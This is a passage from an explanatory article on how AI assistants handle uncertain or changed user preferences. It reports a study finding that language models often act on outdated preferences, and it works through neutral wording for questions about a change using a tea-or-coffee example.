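| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjusts to a new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When the preference was uncertain, people chose replies that asked for information or checked the old preference more than half the time. Even after the user had revised a preference, people chose one of these two replies 45% of the time. Offering options did almost as well as asking, and it lets the user correct the assistant without first answering a question.

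Language models often fail to reply in these ways. Dey and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. When a preference was uncertain, the models picked a suitable reply from a list 82% of the time but wrote one themselves only 37% of the time. In 59% of their own replies, they mainly acted on the old preference. Adding instructions to the prompt did not reliably help, so an assistant may need a separate rule, such as the one in REVOIR, to make it ask.

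### Wording a question about change

Suppose an assistant receives an unexpected order for tea and asks, "Have you switched to tea?" This is a leading question, and a poor choice even for users who answer truthfully. If 10% of such orders are slips, 50% are one-offs, 23% reflect a preference for tea in certain situations, and 17% reflect a lasting change, then 28% of users who say no will want tea again whenever the same situation arises. The assistant will expect them to want coffee.

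Two neutral questions separate the four cases. The assistant can first ask "Tea or coffee?" to catch a slip. If the user says tea, it can ask: "Is that just for today, for certain situations, or from now on?" The replies correspond roughly to the labels in the CAPTURE study:

| Reply | Label | What the assistant should record |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee, sorry" | incorrect | nothing |
| "Just today" | temporary | tea, expiring tonight |
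| "Only in the afternoon" | context-specific | tea in the afternoon, coffee otherwise |
| "From now on" | genuine | tea, with today's date, and coffee as the earlier preference |

The second question asks what the assistant should do rather than why the user ordered tea, and it presents every duration without favoring any. The assistant could vary the order of the options, because people tend to favor certain positions in a list. No study cited here has compared these wordings with others. The right number of questions depends on the stakes, and for a single cup of tea the first may be enough.

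The assistant can also trust some replies more than others. Users generally know whether they pressed the wrong button and what they feel like drinking now, but "from now on" is a prediction. The assistant should check it against later orders instead of repeating the question, partly because being asked can change what people do. When users reply that they don't know yet, the assistant can hold the possible change aside, as CAPTURE does, and bring whatever they order.
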